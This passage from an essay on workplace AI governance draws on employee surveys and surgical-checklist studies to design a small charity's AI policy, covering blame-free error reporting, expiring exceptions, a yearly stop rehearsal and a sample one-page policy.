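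Many employees break the rules they do know about. In the Melbourne survey, 44% of those who used AI at work admitted using it against a policy or guideline, though 13% had done so only rarely. Almost half had put company information, such as sales figures or customer details, into a public AI tool. More than half had used AI without knowing whether they were allowed to, and 61% had at some point avoided revealing that they had used it.

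These figures could be too low, because people tend to understate their own misconduct even in anonymous surveys. But the sample may contain too many keen users of AI. In late 2024, between 58% and 66% of the employees surveyed in each of four countries, including the United States, used AI at work. Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026) reports a lower Gallup figure of 52% for American workers in the second quarter of 2026, even though use had been rising. The two surveys used different questions, which may account for some of the gap.

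Software suppliers publish more dramatic numbers. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a Microsoft and LinkedIn study in which 78% of AI users brought their own tools to work, and an IBM study in which data breaches cost $670,000 more at organisations with a lot of unsanctioned AI use. Microsoft and IBM sell products to organisations worried about such use, so their figures deserve less weight.

### Whether a policy changes what staff do

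In the Melbourne survey, 67% of employees whose organisation had banned generative AI reported breaking rules or similar conduct, compared with 56% where a policy guided its use. The figure was 33% where there was no policy and 38% among employees who didn't know whether there was one. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that bans may be ineffective and that having a policy does not guarantee compliance.

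People can only admit to breaking a rule they know about, so a higher rate of admitted rule-breaking in workplaces with an AI policy does not show that policies cause misuse. Suppose two offices each have 50 staff, 20 of whom paste client details into a free chatbot. One office has an AI policy, and 15 of the 20 realise that they are breaking it. The other has only a general duty of confidentiality, and five of the 20 realise that it covers chatbots. In a survey, 30% of staff in the first office and 10% in the second would admit to breaking rules, although both groups behave identically.

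This does not explain everything, since employees can report an upload without knowing that it broke a rule. Organisations where people use AI more also have more opportunities for misuse, and they may be more likely to write a policy. Gallup finds that AI adoption tends to be stronger where employers have guidelines on responsible use. Misuse can also lead to a ban, as it did in 2023 at Samsung, which banned generative AI tools after employees uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot.

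These surveys show which written AI policies and behaviour occur together, but not whether a policy changes behaviour. To test that, researchers could introduce the same policy in randomly chosen teams and compare records of the tools they used with those of the other teams, rather than rely on self-reports.

Gillespie and colleagues also examined which employees regularly question what AI tells them. Knowledge of AI and skill in using it predicted this much more strongly than governance measures such as policies and monitoring did (coefficients of 0.41 and 0.11). This is also only a correlation, but it is a reason for the charity to let its advisers practise finding errors in AI drafts as well as giving them a policy.

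Researchers have studied information-security policies, such as rules on passwords and confidential files, for much longer. Cram, D'Arcy and Proudfoot (2019), in *Seeing the Forest and the Trees*, combined the results of 95 papers on why employees follow these policies. Compliance was more closely related to employees' attitudes towards it and their own sense of right and wrong than to the threat of punishment. If the same is true of AI policies, the charity should explain how a wrong deadline could lead to a family losing its home, and rely less on threats of discipline. However, most of this research uses questionnaires, many of which ask what people intend to do, so it has much the same weakness as the AI surveys.

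### What happened with surgical checklists

Studies of surgery offer better evidence because researchers can count deaths and complications. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, including the patient's identity, the timing of antibiotics and a count of needles and sponges. The surgical team confirms the items aloud in three stages: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room.

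*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients before and after eight hospitals in eight countries adopted the checklist. Ontario later required its hospitals to report publicly on their use of a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 hospitals. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues) reports a trial at two Norwegian hospitals that introduced the checklist to five surgical specialties in random order.

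| Study | Operations or patients, before and after | Complications | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | 3,733 and 3,955 | 11.0% to 7.0% | 1.5% to 0.8% |
| Urbach and colleagues | About 109,000 and 106,000 | 3.86% to 3.82%, not significant | 0.71% to 0.65%, not significant |
| Haugen and colleagues | 2,212 and 2,263 | 19.9% to 11.5% | 1.6% to 1.0%, not significant |

One explanation for the contrast is that many teams in Ontario adopted the checklist only on paper. In the study by Haynes and colleagues, each hospital had a local leader, training and management support, and staff adapted the list to their own routine. Even so, teams left out at least one of six basic safety steps for 43% of patients, whereas Ontario's hospitals reported almost universal use of their checklists.

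*Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard* (Facey, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) shows how a hospital can report that its teams use a checklist when they don't fully follow it. The researchers observed 51 operations at a large Canadian teaching hospital that had to report how often its teams used the checklist. Nurses often ticked every box in the computer before the team had done the checks. Teams rarely held the discussion required at the end of an operation, but the box for it was always ticked. If a box was left empty, a manager would visit, or weeks later a nurse would receive an error report and be asked to correct the record of something she might not have seen. Nurses could in principle answer "no", but most did not consider that a realistic choice.

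Facey and colleagues studied one hospital between 2017 and 2019, long after the period Urbach and colleagues examined, so their findings don't prove that the same happened across Ontario. The designs of the two larger comparisons also allow other explanations. Before the checklist arrived, Ontario's patients were already about half as likely to die as those in the other comparison, which left less room for improvement. The 95% confidence interval for the checklist's effect on the odds of death in Ontario ran from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase, so a halving of deaths is very unlikely, but a smaller benefit is plausible.

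The eight-hospital study had no control group, and staff may have improved because they knew researchers were watching. At one hospital, teams already completed all six measured steps for 94% of patients before the checklist, and this rate hardly changed, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The new team briefings may have helped, or something other than the checklist may have been responsible.

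The Norwegian trial is evidence that the checklist has some effect, since hospitals did not choose which specialty would start first. The figure of 11.5% covers only operations in which the team completed all three parts of the list. When Haugen and colleagues included the rest, complications fell by 7.5 percentage points instead of 8.4, so leaving those operations out does not explain the result. National requirements don't always fail either. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* describes a Scottish study in which deaths fell by 36.6% in relative terms, although the checklist was part of a wider safety programme. An earlier review of 25 studies, *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, found mixed results.

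The evidence therefore suggests that a written rule can help when people use it, but that a completed form doesn't reliably show that they do. When the charity's checker rereads ten letters a week, she should write down the date or sum she compared and where she found the correct one. This takes a little longer than ticking a box, but it is much harder to do without looking at the file. The form also needs a "not checked" option that staff can choose without getting into trouble.

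### Keeping the policy in use

Staff are more likely to stay with an approved tool if it is nearly as good as the one they would choose themselves. In the Melbourne survey, 70% of employees who used AI at work used free public tools and only 42% used tools from their employer, though many may have had no employer tool available. At the charity, AI saves each adviser about three hours a week on letters, so a ban would tempt advisers to use AI on their own phones. If a letter took 25 minutes with an approved tool and 20 with a forbidden one, switching would save an adviser less than 40 minutes a week.

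This argument for good tools rests mainly on reasoning, because the surveys did not test whether people return to an approved tool when it improves. The list should also be short, because the administrator will probably stop doing her Monday checks properly if she has a dozen tools to check.

Staff also need to be able to report mistakes without blame, or the charity's triggers will not work. Suppose staff notice four serious errors in a year. If they have a 30% chance of reporting each one, there is a 24% chance that the manager hears of none (0.7⁴). If they have an 80% chance of reporting each one, that falls below 1%. The nurses' false ticks and the number of employees who hide their AI use indirectly support blame-free reporting, but neither study tested it.

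The charity promises not to discipline anyone for a mistake they report the same day. The promise does not cover someone who hides an error or keeps putting client data into a forbidden tool. It also cannot bind a professional regulator, and the manager should tell staff this when she makes the promise.

#### Exceptions that run out

Sometimes a rule will not fit the case, and if the charity has no way to allow an exception, staff will make their own and keep quiet about it. If it allows exceptions without an end date, a temporary arrangement can become permanent because nobody remembers to end it. The charity therefore keeps a log of exceptions.

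| Exception | Reason | Ends | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser may dictate notes into an unapproved app, without names | Broken wrist | 14 March | Ended on time |
| Five letters checked a week instead of ten | The usual checker is on leave | 28 March | Ended; a second adviser now knows how to check |
| An unapproved translation tool for one client's letter, without names | No interpreter before the hearing | 9 April | Third such request this year, so the charity will test the tool for its approved list |

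Each exception expires on its end date unless the service manager renews it in writing. The log also helps her find rules that need changing. For example, three requests for a translation tool suggest that the approved list lacks something advisers need, which she would not learn if they used the tool secretly.

Only the trustees can approve lifting a suspension or shortening a test. The service manager cannot use an exception to do either, because that would let her avoid the restart condition. The case for keeping an exception log is based on reasoning, and the only evidence for it is indirect, from the nurses who had no workable way to answer "no".

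#### One rehearsal a year

Without a rehearsal, the charity may learn during a real incident that the stop doesn't work. Once a year, on a date staff know in advance, the service manager announces an invented error at ten in the morning. The administrator removes the drafting tool from all accounts and notes how long it takes. The advisers write that day's letters without AI, and at four o'clock everyone spends 20 minutes listing what went wrong, which might include someone still having access through her phone or standard letters quoting last year's benefit rates.

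The charity sends about 12 letters a day, so writing them all from scratch would take an extra five hours, or just under 40 minutes for each adviser. That is little time to spend finding out whether the fallback works, though a rehearsal on a quiet day will make the fallback look easier than it would be in a busy week.

In the experiments on if-then plans, rehearsed plans had larger effects, but most of those plans were for individuals pursuing their own goals. It is unknown whether a yearly rehearsal makes an office more likely to stop using AI when it should.

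#### Changing the rules at a calm time

If managers could rewrite a clause during an incident, they could avoid any stop they disliked. The charity therefore doesn't let anyone loosen a clause while a stop under it is in force or for a month afterwards, though it can tighten a clause at any time. The change log records who proposed each change and why.

Sometimes the rule itself will be the problem. If a stop means that the charity will miss appeal deadlines, the trustees can approve an exception for named cases, lasting no more than a week, and decide later whether to change the clause. This deals with the emergency without changing the rule for everyone else.

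At the yearly review, the trustees compare the policy with its first version as well as with last year's, because small changes can add up, as they did in some developers' policies. If the weekly check shrank by one letter a year, after five years the charity would be checking half as many letters as it first promised. Those developers' amendments and the constitutional delays described earlier make the danger plausible, but no study has tested in a small office whether comparing the policy with its first version helps.

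### When one page is enough

Someone who runs a very small team may object that the team needs good judgement more than documents. In an office of three, everybody can see what the others are doing, and a manager who spends an afternoon on a policy has less time to read the letters. No policy can cover every problem, so somebody will have to use judgement anyway.

Much of this is right, and a small team should leave out most of the procedures above. But skilled people who work closely together still forget routine steps. In the eight-hospital study, surgical teams correctly gave antibiotics to 56% of the patients who needed them before the checklist was introduced, and to 83% afterwards. The comparison has limits, because remembering a routine step is easier than deciding to stop profitable work. But pressure makes that decision harder, which is a reason to write it down in advance.

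A one-page policy is enough if everybody in the office can name every use of AI, a person reads everything before it goes out, and no AI tool can send, buy or delete anything by itself. The accountancy practice meets these conditions, and its whole policy could read as follows.

> **Use.** We use one chatbot, through office accounts, to draft letters and summarise tax guidance. Nobody enters a client's name, tax number or bank details. **Checks.** Whoever signs a letter checks every figure against the client's file. Once a month, someone rereads ten letters that they did not sign. **Stop.** If a chatbot mistake reaches a client, everybody stops using the chatbot for client work that day. Any of us may call the stop. Nobody gets into trouble for reporting a mistake. **Restart.** The manager, or her deputy when she is away, lets us start again after finding out how the mistake got through and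 changing the check. **Changes.** We write every exception and change below, with the reason, and give each exception an end date. Nobody loosens a rule during a stop. We reread this page every March and practise one stop each year.

Advice on surgical checklists also gives some support for keeping the text short. Harvard School of Public Health's *Hospital sites demonstrate surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications* quotes advice that checklists should be short, extremely simple and carefully tested in real work. The practice can test its page by having a new trainee read it once, then asking what she would do if a client rang about a wrong figure. If she can't answer, the page needs rewriting.

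An accountant who works alone can use the same page, but nobody will notice if she ignores it. She could remove the clients' details from ten letters a quarter and swap them with another accountant, so that someone else checks some of her work.

The advice charity needs more than one page, because its website assistant answers people before any adviser has read the answer, and other agencies rely on its case notes. The charity can give each use of AI its own page, so that an adviser who uses it only for letters needs to read only the page about letters. The sampling tables and restart tests can go in an appendix for the people who use them.
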